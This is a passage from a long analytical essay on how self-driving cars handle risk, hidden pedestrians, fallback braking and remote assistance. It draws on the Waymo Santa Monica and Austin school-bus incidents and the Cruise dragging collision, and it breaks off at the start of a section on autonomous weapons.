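All these planners need a list of road users with their positions and speeds. A network that turns camera images directly into a steering command or a planned path doesn't have to produce one. Its internal values may contain information about a cyclist, but none of them has to represent the probability of hitting her or the harm it would do. Without such values, the car can't apply a rule such as "no road user may face a risk above 0.01". Designers can penalise risky behaviour during training, as Li and Okhrin did, but this teaches the network to tend to avoid risk without giving the car a risk estimate to check against a limit while driving.

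Developers of such networks reply that the problem lies in the formulas themselves. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from driving data. He gave the example of a car that can either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Traditional software would need a rule for every such trade-off, while a network can learn from how people handle it. He also said that a network trained to turn images into driving controls can still produce outputs people can inspect, such as a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene.

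The levelling-down problem suggests that he is right that good formulas are hard to write. But human drivers often pass cyclists too closely, and a network that learns from them may do the same. A regulator can find the weight that an explicit formula gives to a cyclist's risk and demand a higher one. With a network, the regulator would have to test how the car behaves around cyclists and ask for retraining if the results are bad. Even if the network produces an output that people can inspect, the steering may not depend on it.

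Some networks, such as the 2023 research system UniAD, train tracking, prediction and planning together but keep them as separate parts, so engineers can see which road users the system has tracked. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents RiskMonitor, a program that reads the internal signals of such networks and estimates the risk of a collision. With its alarm set to go off in 10% of harmless cases, one version caught 57 to 66% of the collisions with objects that the network had detected, and another caught 70 to 79%.

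Both did less well when the planner had missed the object, but the internal signals still contained some information about it. UniAD, for example, continued to give weight to road users that its tracker had lost. A conventional planner can't do this if the perception system has already removed the cyclist from the list. An alarm in one out of ten harmless cases is far too frequent for hard braking, but a car could brake gently in response.

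## People hidden from view and the choice of speed

Tracking software can keep a cyclist on its list for a while after the detector loses her, but it has no entry for someone who has been behind a parked van the whole time. A detector that mislabels a person still reports something in the right place, whereas a blocked view, or *occlusion*, produces no report. The planner therefore has to allow for people whom no sensor has detected, mainly by choosing how fast to drive.

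### Assuming that somebody will step out

In worst-case prediction, the planner treats every hidden place next to the road as if a person were there and about to step out. The car may go only as fast as still lets it stop in time. Suppose the nearest such place is d metres ahead, the delay before braking is ρ seconds, and the brakes take b metres per second off the speed every second. A car travelling at v covers v × ρ before it starts to slow and v² ÷ 2b while it slows, so the highest speed allowed is

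v = √(b²ρ² + 2bd) − bρ

With 10 metres of clear road, a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², this gives √144.4 − 2.1, or 9.9 metres per second (about 36 km/h). The last column is for a slower computer on a wet road.

| Clear road | 0.3 s delay, 7 m/s² | 0.7 s delay, 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 13 km/h | 8 km/h |
| 5 m | 23 km/h | 16 km/h |
| 10 m | 36 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 20 m | 53 km/h | 40 km/h |
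| 30 m | 67 km/h | 51 km/h |

Beside a row of parked vans, the next gap may be only two metres ahead. But a person stepping out of it still has to cross the space between the vans and the car, which takes t seconds. If the car is near enough to pass the gap within that time, it can carry on. From any farther away it must be able to stop, so its stopping distance can't exceed v × t. That gives a simple limit:

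v ≤ 2b × (t − ρ)

| Space between the vans and the car | Person walks out at 1.5 m/s | Person runs out at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2 km/h | No speed is slow enough |
| 1 m | 18 km/h | 2 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 35 km/h | 10 km/h |
| 2 m | 52 km/h | 18 km/h |

These figures are for the faster computer on a dry road. The person could still run into the side of a car that passes first. Moving a metre farther from the vans helps a great deal, if there is room. Assuming that people walk also helps a great deal, but children often run.

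Planners can allow a higher speed while still assuming the worst case. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) describes methods that use what the car saw earlier to rule out some hidden positions. If the car saw one second ago that the pavement behind a van was empty within five metres of the van's corner, a child running at 3 m/s can't have reached that corner yet.

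The car will also see more as it gets closer. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a planner that builds a tree of possible manoeuvres, with separate branches for whether or not a hidden vehicle appears. At 50 km/h, the car with the faster computer needs 18 metres to stop, so it can keep its speed until it is 18 metres from a blind corner and brake then if it still can't see round it. In a simulated scenario, the planner was less cautious than it otherwise would have been and kept its guarantee against collisions. Such a guarantee depends on an assumed top speed for whoever is hidden.

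Some models also assign a value to getting a better view. *Active inference as a general framework for modeling human driving behavior* (Engström, O'Kelly and colleagues) describes a simulated driver who, when passing an obstruction, first moves to see around it and then speeds up.

### When no speed is slow enough

The half-metre row in the table is a small example of the freezing robot problem, in which a machine that rules out every possible harm can't move at all. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the problem in 2010 for robots in crowds. Someone who may walk in any direction at 1.5 m/s could be anywhere within a circle of radius 4.5 metres three seconds from now. If people are standing every eight metres along a kerb, their circles block a path two metres out from it, even if nobody intends to cross.

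The proposed remedy was to predict that people make room for a robot as it approaches. That works in a crowd because people and the robot can see each other, but when a van hides a child from a car, the child may not see the car either.

Stopping does not remove the risk, since a stationary car can cause a rear-end collision or block an ambulance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't prevent surrounding cars from hitting it. They write that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

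### What a "reasonable" driver assumes

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors worked at Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driving technology. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), is a mathematical version of the duty of care in civil law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they might harm others. It has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

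For the first rule, they calculate the gap a car needs behind another:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ 2b_min − v_f² ÷ 2b_max

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at a during its delay ρ and then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. If both travel at 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, a of 2 m/s², b_min of 5 m/s² and b_max of 8 m/s², the gap is 13 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 25 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that cars never collide if everyone follows the rules and the assumptions hold. They want regulators to set the numbers, because the numbers determine what each driver may assume about the others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the result as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission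 to drive assertively, with society deciding the boundary between the two.

Under the visibility rule, a driver can't excuse a crash by saying "but I couldn't see him". But if a car had to assume that every hidden spot contained a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed, it could never leave a side street, so RSS limits what a driver has to expect from a hidden road user. Suppose a car needs three seconds to cross a junction and assumes that nobody on the main road exceeds 50 km/h. It then has to see 42 metres along that road. A vehicle just beyond that distance travelling at 70 km/h reaches the junction in just over two seconds and hits the car while it is still crossing.

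Under RSS the speeding driver would be responsible for that crash. The "reasonable" assumptions guarantee only that the car won't be to blame, not that nobody will be hurt. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian stands at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed, and if she steps out too late for it to stop, it isn't responsible. In another, a pedestrian standing on a residential street needs only 50 centimetres of space around her, because the model assumes she will accelerate for at most half a second and then stop, which a seven-year-old chasing a ball doesn't do. Young children are the most likely to break the assumptions, and they are also the people German law largely excuses and parked cars hide most easily.

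### Delay for many, danger to a few

Probabilistic prediction estimates how likely a hidden person is to act in a given way, not just what the person might do. Some planners learn these probabilities from traffic data. They then estimate a much higher probability for a street outside a school at half past eight in the morning than for the same street at midnight, so the car slows down only in the morning.

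Suppose a car with the faster computer passes a van, and somebody might step out 10 metres ahead. At 36 km/h the car can stop in time. At 50 km/h it hits the person at 38 km/h, but it covers 100 metres 2.9 seconds sooner. Suppose also that the designers count hitting someone at 50 km/h as equal to 100,000 hours of delay, and that harm again grows with the square of impact speed. The collision at 38 km/h then counts as about 58,000 hours. With one passenger in the car, slowing down is worthwhile if the chance of somebody stepping out is above about one in 72 million. For a bus carrying 50 people, the chance must be above about one in 1.4 million, because slowing down delays all of them.

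A probability that small is hard to check. A company would need records of several hundred million passes to tell one in 72 million from one in 20 million, and more if it wanted separate figures for schools, bars and bus stops. If most of its data came from the middle of the day, the estimate could be badly wrong for the school run. The worst-case method doesn't require this probability, which is a strong reason to prefer it wherever it still lets the car move.

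Neither method avoids the moral question. Suppose a fleet passes a million vans a day, with a one-in-ten-million chance each time that somebody steps out. Slowing to 36 km/h delays its passengers by a total of about 800 hours a day, though each delay lasts less than three seconds. Driving at 50 km/h means hitting somebody about every ten days. The formula adds up the three-second delays as if one person had suffered them all. Philosophers who deny that any number of neck injuries could equal a death would have even more reason to object to adding up delays this short. The sum also ignores who bears the harm, as it does with needless braking.

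When a child appears 10 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, no braking rule can bring the impact speed below 38 km/h. The important decision came earlier, when an engineer chose how fast the car should assume hidden pedestrians walk, or how much weight to give delay. Nobody was in danger then, and the choice probably looked like a technical setting. Cities make the same choice more openly when they set a lower speed limit near a school.

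### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the taxi was empty, having just dropped off a passenger at the school. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road, passing between it and the large SUV in front. The weather was clear and the road dry. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

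According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h), a difference that Waymo calls a demonstration of the safety benefit.

That comparison covers only braking. Waymo's post doesn't name the model, but the company's established one is NIEON, which Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. NIEON gives the simulated human the same approach speed as the Waymo car. If Waymo used it here, the simulated human also approached at 17 mph, and the result doesn't show whether that speed was sensible.

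The company's own figures suggest that if the car had been in the same place at 15 mph when she appeared, the same braking would have stopped it before it reached her. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes as much road as stopping from √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph. The last two rows below are calculations that assume braking of 7 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds for the car. Under these assumptions, Waymo's figures imply a delay of 0.6 seconds for the human.

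| Driver | Approach speed | Speed on reaching the girl |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Waymo's attentive human | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Waymo car, driving slower | 15 mph | Stops in time |
| Attentive human, driving slower | 13 mph | Stops in time |

A human with half the car's reaction speed would thus have avoided her by driving 4 mph slower. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made essentially this criticism in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), arguing that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and would not have needed a panic stop.

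The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before. It may have been, but that doesn't follow. On the same assumptions, the girl appeared about six metres before the impact, so the car had about six metres between the end of the school zone and that point to go from 15 to 17 mph, which would have taken only a gentle acceleration of 1 m/s².

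NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, raises the question of whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the time of day and the children nearby. It mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and says the girl ran from behind one of those vehicles. The NTSB's later account, based on video, instead describes a queue of vehicles. That account is preliminary and names no cause.

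Waymo (2026) has announced a model, ReD, that could address the criticism. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) developed it with Delft University of Technology and present it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. The announcement includes no result for Santa Monica.

### Crash rates and explicit rules

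One collision can't show whether a fleet is safe. In the most recent independent comparison, *Rise of the machines* from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles that Waymo's cars covered between 2021 and 2024. They read the company's crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Weighting each city by Waymo's mileage gives a reduction of about 67%.

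| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's rate relative to humans (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hitting a vehicle from behind | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall result is strong, even though the researchers had to judge which crashes were reportable and relied on Waymo's mileage figures. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars no more often than they rear-ended each other, so frequent needless braking doesn't seem to have cancelled out the benefit.

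The numbers are too small to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers for pedestrians and cyclists, or whether they cause fewer deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate it would have had about 1.1, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. Waymo's own research is more favourable. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Driverless Cars Are Better Than Humans At Avoiding Crashes* reports 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that being safer than them is still "an unlivable standard".

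General caution can evidently prevent many of the crashes that people once expected ethical rules to handle. Keeping a distance and paying constant attention prevent most rear-end collisions without anyone having to rank the victims. But deciding how slowly to pass a parked van that may hide someone requires putting a number on how much delay a stranger's safety is worth. A fleet's total crash rate also doesn't show who bears the remaining risk. Waymo's rate could fall, for example, while cyclists near its cars were no safer than before.

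Some explicit rules also protect hidden people in ways that crash counts barely reflect. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, whether or not they can see a child. The rule suits a machine well because sensors can detect the lights and the stop arm even when they can't detect a child. Yet NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car passing such a bus in Austin, Texas, eleven days before the Santa Monica collision. Waymo had already recalled its software over the problem.

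In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether that recall had worked in 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* states that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix, and that Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. A car that drives past an extended stop arm will usually hit nobody, so its crash rate can stay low until a child walks out from in front of the bus.

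## Default actions and human help when information is missing

The school-bus rule requires drivers to stop whether or not anyone can see a child. Some engineers and philosophers would treat most emergencies the same way. The car would carry out a *fallback action* instead of estimating everyone's risk. A fallback action is what a machine does by default when it cannot continue normally. The usual proposal is to brake as hard as the tyres allow and stay in the lane.

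To brake in its lane, a car only has to detect where the lane runs and that something is in it. It doesn't have to classify the object, estimate a person's age or count the people on the pavement. Other road users can predict braking because they expect it from a driver in trouble. Designers also don't have to choose a victim. Anyone the car hits was already in its path, so the software never makes the kind of comparison between people that German rules on unavoidable crashes largely forbid.

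### Davnall's case against swerving

In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Rebecca Davnall (2019) uses physics to justify this default. She considers a well-maintained car that is too close to an obstacle to stop. It can brake in a straight line or swerve while braking. Either way it will hit something, though not another moving vehicle. She concludes that the car should always brake in a straight line, whatever is in front of it.

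Her argument starts with the tyres. A rolling tyre grips the road better than a sliding one, but only up to a limit, and braking and steering both draw on the same limited grip. The two forces act at right angles, so the usual approximation is

√(braking² + steering²) ≤ total grip

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when its brakes take effect 10 metres from a person, and its tyres can supply 7 m/s² of acceleration in total. The car has to move about 1.5 metres sideways to miss the person.

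| | Brake straight | Brake and swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Grip used for steering | 0 | 4 m/s² |
| Grip left for braking | 7 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Sideways movement after 10 m | 0 | 1.55 m |
| Speed after 10 m | 26 km/h | 34 km/h |

The swerving car misses the person but is going 8 km/h faster. If it hits somebody else at that point, and harm grows with the square of speed, it does about 70% more harm.

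These figures make swerving look better than it is, because they assume that the car turns instantly and that the software's estimate of the tyres' grip is exact. If the estimate is too high, the tyres slide and the car may spin. A spinning car can hit things with its side, which has no crumple zone to protect the people inside. Davnall cites figures of 3% for a driver's risk of death in a 30-mph frontal impact and 25% in a side impact.

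To outweigh these drawbacks of swerving, hitting whatever is beside the road would have to be much less bad than hitting whatever is in the lane, and the car would need enough information to establish that. Davnall thinks it would hardly ever have enough. People at the front of a group hide those behind them. A single frail person may suffer more than several sturdy ones. Children who have run into the road may jump back towards the pavement, into the path of the swerve.

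Even her easiest case requires a lot of information. A single pedestrian steps in front of an empty car on a straight road with flat verges and nobody else around. Before swerving, the car would need to confirm that it can turn sharply enough, that the grip is the same all the way across, that the verge has no hidden bump or ditch, and that the pedestrian won't jump in the same direction.

I think she is right about the dilemma she defines, but "always" is too strong for ordinary emergencies, where one of the paths may well be clear. On the figures above, swerving does 1.7 times as much harm as staying in the lane if it hits somebody, so it has the lower expected harm whenever the chance of hitting somebody is below about 59%. The risk of a skid and the chance that the person in the lane is a false alarm both lower that threshold, but neither brings it to zero on a wide, dry, empty street.

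Davnall's best reply is that designers have to choose one policy for every car of a model, and a car allowed to swerve based on its own estimate will sometimes swerve because of a reflection. This supports requiring strong evidence before a car swerves, but not banning swerving completely.

### Trucks, tailgaters and tarpaulins

Davnall admits that other vehicles make the default harder to defend. If a heavy truck drifts out of its lane towards the car, stopping does little to soften the crash. Mounting a low kerb and then braking might be safer, if there is room and nobody is on the pavement. She still thinks braking is a good start, since a slower car can turn more sharply and the truck's driver gets more time to correct.

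Braking directly increases the risk of a rear-end crash. In Davnall's example, a tarpaulin blows off a vehicle in the next lane while a large truck follows too closely. It would be better to brake moderately and run over the tarpaulin than to make an emergency stop. But the software would have to be sure that the object is a tarpaulin, and stopping by default was attractive because it didn't require that kind of identification. Davnall points out that cars protect their occupants fairly well in rear-end crashes, and that the law generally blames the driver behind. Legal blame matters for the manufacturer's liability, but it doesn't reduce injuries. She claims only that an emergency-stop policy is "at least good enough to be worth considering" when several vehicles are involved.

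The default of braking in a straight line still requires some information about the road. On a bend, a car must also steer to stay in its lane, which uses grip that braking needs. Davnall proposes that cars take tight corners and narrow lanes slowly enough to have grip to spare. This requires information about the lane's shape, which a car needs to drive at all, but not about who is nearby.

### Whether people accept the default

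In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues tested whether the public would accept a car that stays in its lane and brakes. They ran two experiments with 1,638 participants in total. In the first, a self-driving car had to stay in its lane or swerve, and each action could lead to a collision with a different road user. The researchers told some participants how likely each collision was and told others that the likelihood was unknown.

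Participants' preferences and moral judgements varied considerably with the probabilities of a collision when they knew them, but their answers varied less when they didn't. Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard staying in the lane and making an emergency stop as a reasonable default, even where it doesn't minimise the expected loss. For example, if staying carried a 60% chance of hitting somebody, swerving carried a 50% chance, and the two collisions were equally bad, a rule that minimised expected loss would make the car swerve.

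In the second experiment, people judged the car after it had hit somebody. Learning about a bad outcome usually makes people judge a decision more harshly, even if it was sensible at the time. This happened less when the car had stayed in its lane than when it had swerved.

That result is useful to manufacturers, which will have to defend their software after crashes. It is weaker evidence about what cars ought to do. Participants may have preferred braking because they believed it was safer, and better information could then change their minds. Or they may have objected to steering danger towards a bystander. Two experiments by one team about hypothetical crashes are also a weak basis for a rule that would cover millions of cars.

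### The Cruise collision

Once the car has stopped, it has to decide whether to stay where it is. Suppose it is in a fast lane just beyond a bend, where drivers approaching at 100 km/h first see it from 60 metres away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² hits it at about 82 km/h. Robotaxi companies therefore often program a second fallback, pulling over to the side of the road. To choose between the two, the software has to classify the situation, and it can get this wrong.

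On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her and stopped, then moved forward again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes the collision in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

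Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found that the front of the car had hit the woman, but the software classified the collision as a side impact. Her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras, yet the software did not track them, and its position data contained an error. The car then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a side impact, when it should have stayed where it was.

Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another vehicle, because it clears the lane. The Cruise car's software had recorded that kind of collision, so the car pulled over, which was the wrong response to the collision that had actually happened. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without checking. Not knowing where the woman was would be reason enough for such a driver to stay put.

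The threshold formula gives the same answer. If dragging somebody is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay still whenever the chance that somebody is underneath exceeds about 0.1%. The chance is far higher when a car has just hit a pedestrian and its sensors can't find her. But a planner that works from a list of tracked objects has no entry for her. Designers could have the software treat a person's sudden disappearance as evidence that she is under the car, just as they can have it allow for people hidden behind parked vans.

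In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their collision-detection software so that a car would remain stationary after a crash like this one. The change makes cars stay still more often, which also blocks more lanes. Staying still can also be wrong, for example if a wheel is resting on somebody or the car has stopped on a railway crossing. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so there is little evidence of how well the new rule worked in traffic.

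Regulators also lacked facts. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October, before the company briefed officials. In those briefings, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video but didn't mention the dragging aloud, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of withholding what had happened. Quinn Emanuel leaned towards the view that Cruise meant to disclose everything, but Cruise and General Motors were the law firm's clients, and it interviewed no regulators.

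In Waymo's collision with the girl in Santa Monica, by contrast, the NTSB reports that the car kept braking after it hit her and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A Waymo employee in Novi, Michigan, called emergency services and later gave the car directions for pulling over.

### When there is time to ask a person

Waymo calls this kind of help *remote assistance*. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. The software sends them a question when it needs information, and it can use or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty worldwide at any moment, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one person for every 43 cars, and at most about 1.8 minutes of a worker's time per ride.

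The data take a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. At 50 km/h, a car covers 4.2 metres during the round trip to an American centre and 6.9 metres during the round trip to one abroad. If a worker needs five seconds to look at the images, understand the question and answer it, the car covers another 69 metres. If the answer means the car must stop, it needs 14 metres more, assuming the tyres have enough grip to brake at 7 m/s². The software would therefore have to send its question about 90 metres in advance for either centre.

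A remote worker therefore can't help with a dark shape 30 metres ahead, which the car reaches in just over two seconds. At 10 km/h, however, the car travels only about 15 metres while it waits the same five seconds for an answer and then stops. Human help therefore depends on the default action having already slowed or stopped the car.

Remote workers are also better suited to questions whose answers won't change within a few seconds, such as whether a vehicle is a school bus or what a police officer's handwritten sign means. A person may understand such a sign when the software can't. A child running at 3 metres per second moves 15 metres in the five seconds the worker spends thinking, so an answer about where she is may be useless by the time it arrives.

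A remote worker can give the car a wrong answer, and the car can mislead the worker. Both depend on the same cameras, so the worker can interpret an image better than the car but can't see around a parked van. A flashing light may look unlit if the video freezes or stutters. The wording of the question also matters, because a worker asked whether a bus has its lights on may focus on the lights and overlook a child beside the bus.

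In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies about the remote staff who help their self-driving cars. All seven refused to disclose how often the cars need help, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether requests are rare or whether workers rush through them. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, while the other companies' staff generally only give advice.

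Companies reported average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds or more, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. The senator's office stresses these delays but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote advice. The research it cites, which suggests that 300 milliseconds can be dangerous, is about driving a car remotely. Half a second hardly matters for a stopped car, but a complete loss of connection is more serious. Several companies told the office that their cars typically pull over when this happens, which is the manoeuvre that went wrong in San Francisco.

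Every company also assured the senator that its software would ignore dangerous advice. This assurance is weakest when the advice matters most, because the software needs evidence to reject a wrong answer, and it asks for help when its own evidence is inconclusive.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

The best-documented failure of remote advice happened in Austin, Texas, after months of trouble with school buses. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open its first evaluation on 17 October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) put the number of cars involved at about 2,000. In Austin alone, the school district had documented 19 violations by the time Waymo announced a recall that December. Claims Journal reports that in one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

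Waymo gives its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it submitted on 10 December 2025. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way.

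These cars had generally slowed or stopped for the bus correctly, but a second default, "don't block a bus", then overrode the first. Each default is reasonable by itself. The mistake came from predicting what the bus would do, when its lights and stop arm already meant that the cars had to stay stopped. After the update, the second default no longer overrides the first, so a car doesn't move out of the way when it should stay stopped for a school bus.

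Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025, before it formally recalled the software in 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to illegal school bus passing, the last on 14 November. The company believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those might have involved cars still waiting for the update, which Waymo installed in stages, but this can't explain the further incidents in 2026.

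At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The NTSB used video to reconstruct what happened. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same, but nobody was hurt.

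The software had already chosen the safe action but abandoned it because a remote worker gave a wrong answer. A better rule for combining the software's estimate with the worker's answer would have kept the car stopped. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software estimates a 90% chance that the bus's signals are active and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule lowers the 90% to about 16%, which is still far too high a chance of driving past children boarding a bus when the car could wait a little longer. If the software had started at 99%, the chance would still be 67%.

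Uber's operator in Tempe, who was looking down before the fatal crash, failed to correct the software when it was necessary, while the remote worker in Austin made a correction that wasn't needed. Waymo could therefore require a car to wait until its cameras detect that a school bus's stop arms have folded in, whatever the remote worker replies. If an arm were broken, the car would be held up until a second worker had checked.

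The problem continued after January. Education Week (2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 incidents when the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB later added an incident in Austin on 25 March to its investigation.

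On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall worked, and it is also examining why the incidents continued (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and not every illegal pass leads to a citation.

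### Known causes and open ones

The incidents seem to have at least two causes, and investigators have not finished with either.

| Incidents | What is known | What is open |
|---|---|---|
| September to mid-November 2025 | Waymo traced them to its August software, which made cars move off to avoid blocking the bus | Whether this explains every incident in the period |
| 12 January 2026 | A remote worker gave a wrong answer, and the car then passed the bus | Why the worker was wrong, and why the software accepted the answer |
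| Other incidents after the update | Most of the incidents NHTSA counted belong here | Their causes, and whether the update was inadequate |

The explanation in the first row comes from the manufacturer. It fits the timing, because Waymo's first known case was on 22 September, shortly after the new software reached most of the fleet. But Atlanta's count of nine incidents starts in May, and the new software can't have caused any that happened before August.

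The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that other cars passing the bus prompted the Waymo's question in the January incident. In its published account, the NTSB gives the order of events but doesn't say that one caused the other. If The Star is right, other drivers' violations made the software less confident in a correct decision. The worker may also have seen traffic passing the bus and been influenced by it, but nobody has published what was on the worker's screen.

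The senator's office asks whether the worker had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection gave the worker an outdated picture. Half of Waymo's remote staff work abroad and need only a local licence, but this worker was in Michigan, so a foreign licence is an unlikely explanation. Delay is also unlikely, because the car was stationary and the stop arms were still out when it drove off. The office also asks why the software followed the advice, which seems by far the most important question.

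The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in early 2027 at the soonest.

In 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the times when children are getting on and off buses, and it repeated the request in January. This default requires only a clock and a school calendar, so it doesn't depend on cameras, predictions or remote workers. But people who would have taken a Waymo at those times would often travel with a human driver instead, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's.

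## Autonomous weapons and doubt about who is a civilian

An autonomous weapon that can't tell whether someone is a civilian can hold fire by default, just as a driverless car can wait when it can't tell whether a school bus is loading. The law of war requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Sensors also give much weaker evidence of whether someone is a fighter than of whether someone is a pedestrian.

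An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human input once somebody has activated it. Wood (2026) points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that this definition covers the guns that have protected warships from missiles for decades, missiles that home in on radar, and many drones that guide themselves to a target. Most of these weapons attack equipment, but doubt about civilians is hardest to deal with in weapons that attack people.

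### What an attacker has to perceive

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Most states have joined it, but the United States has never ratified it.

| Article | What it requires | What the attacker has to perceive |
|---|---|---|
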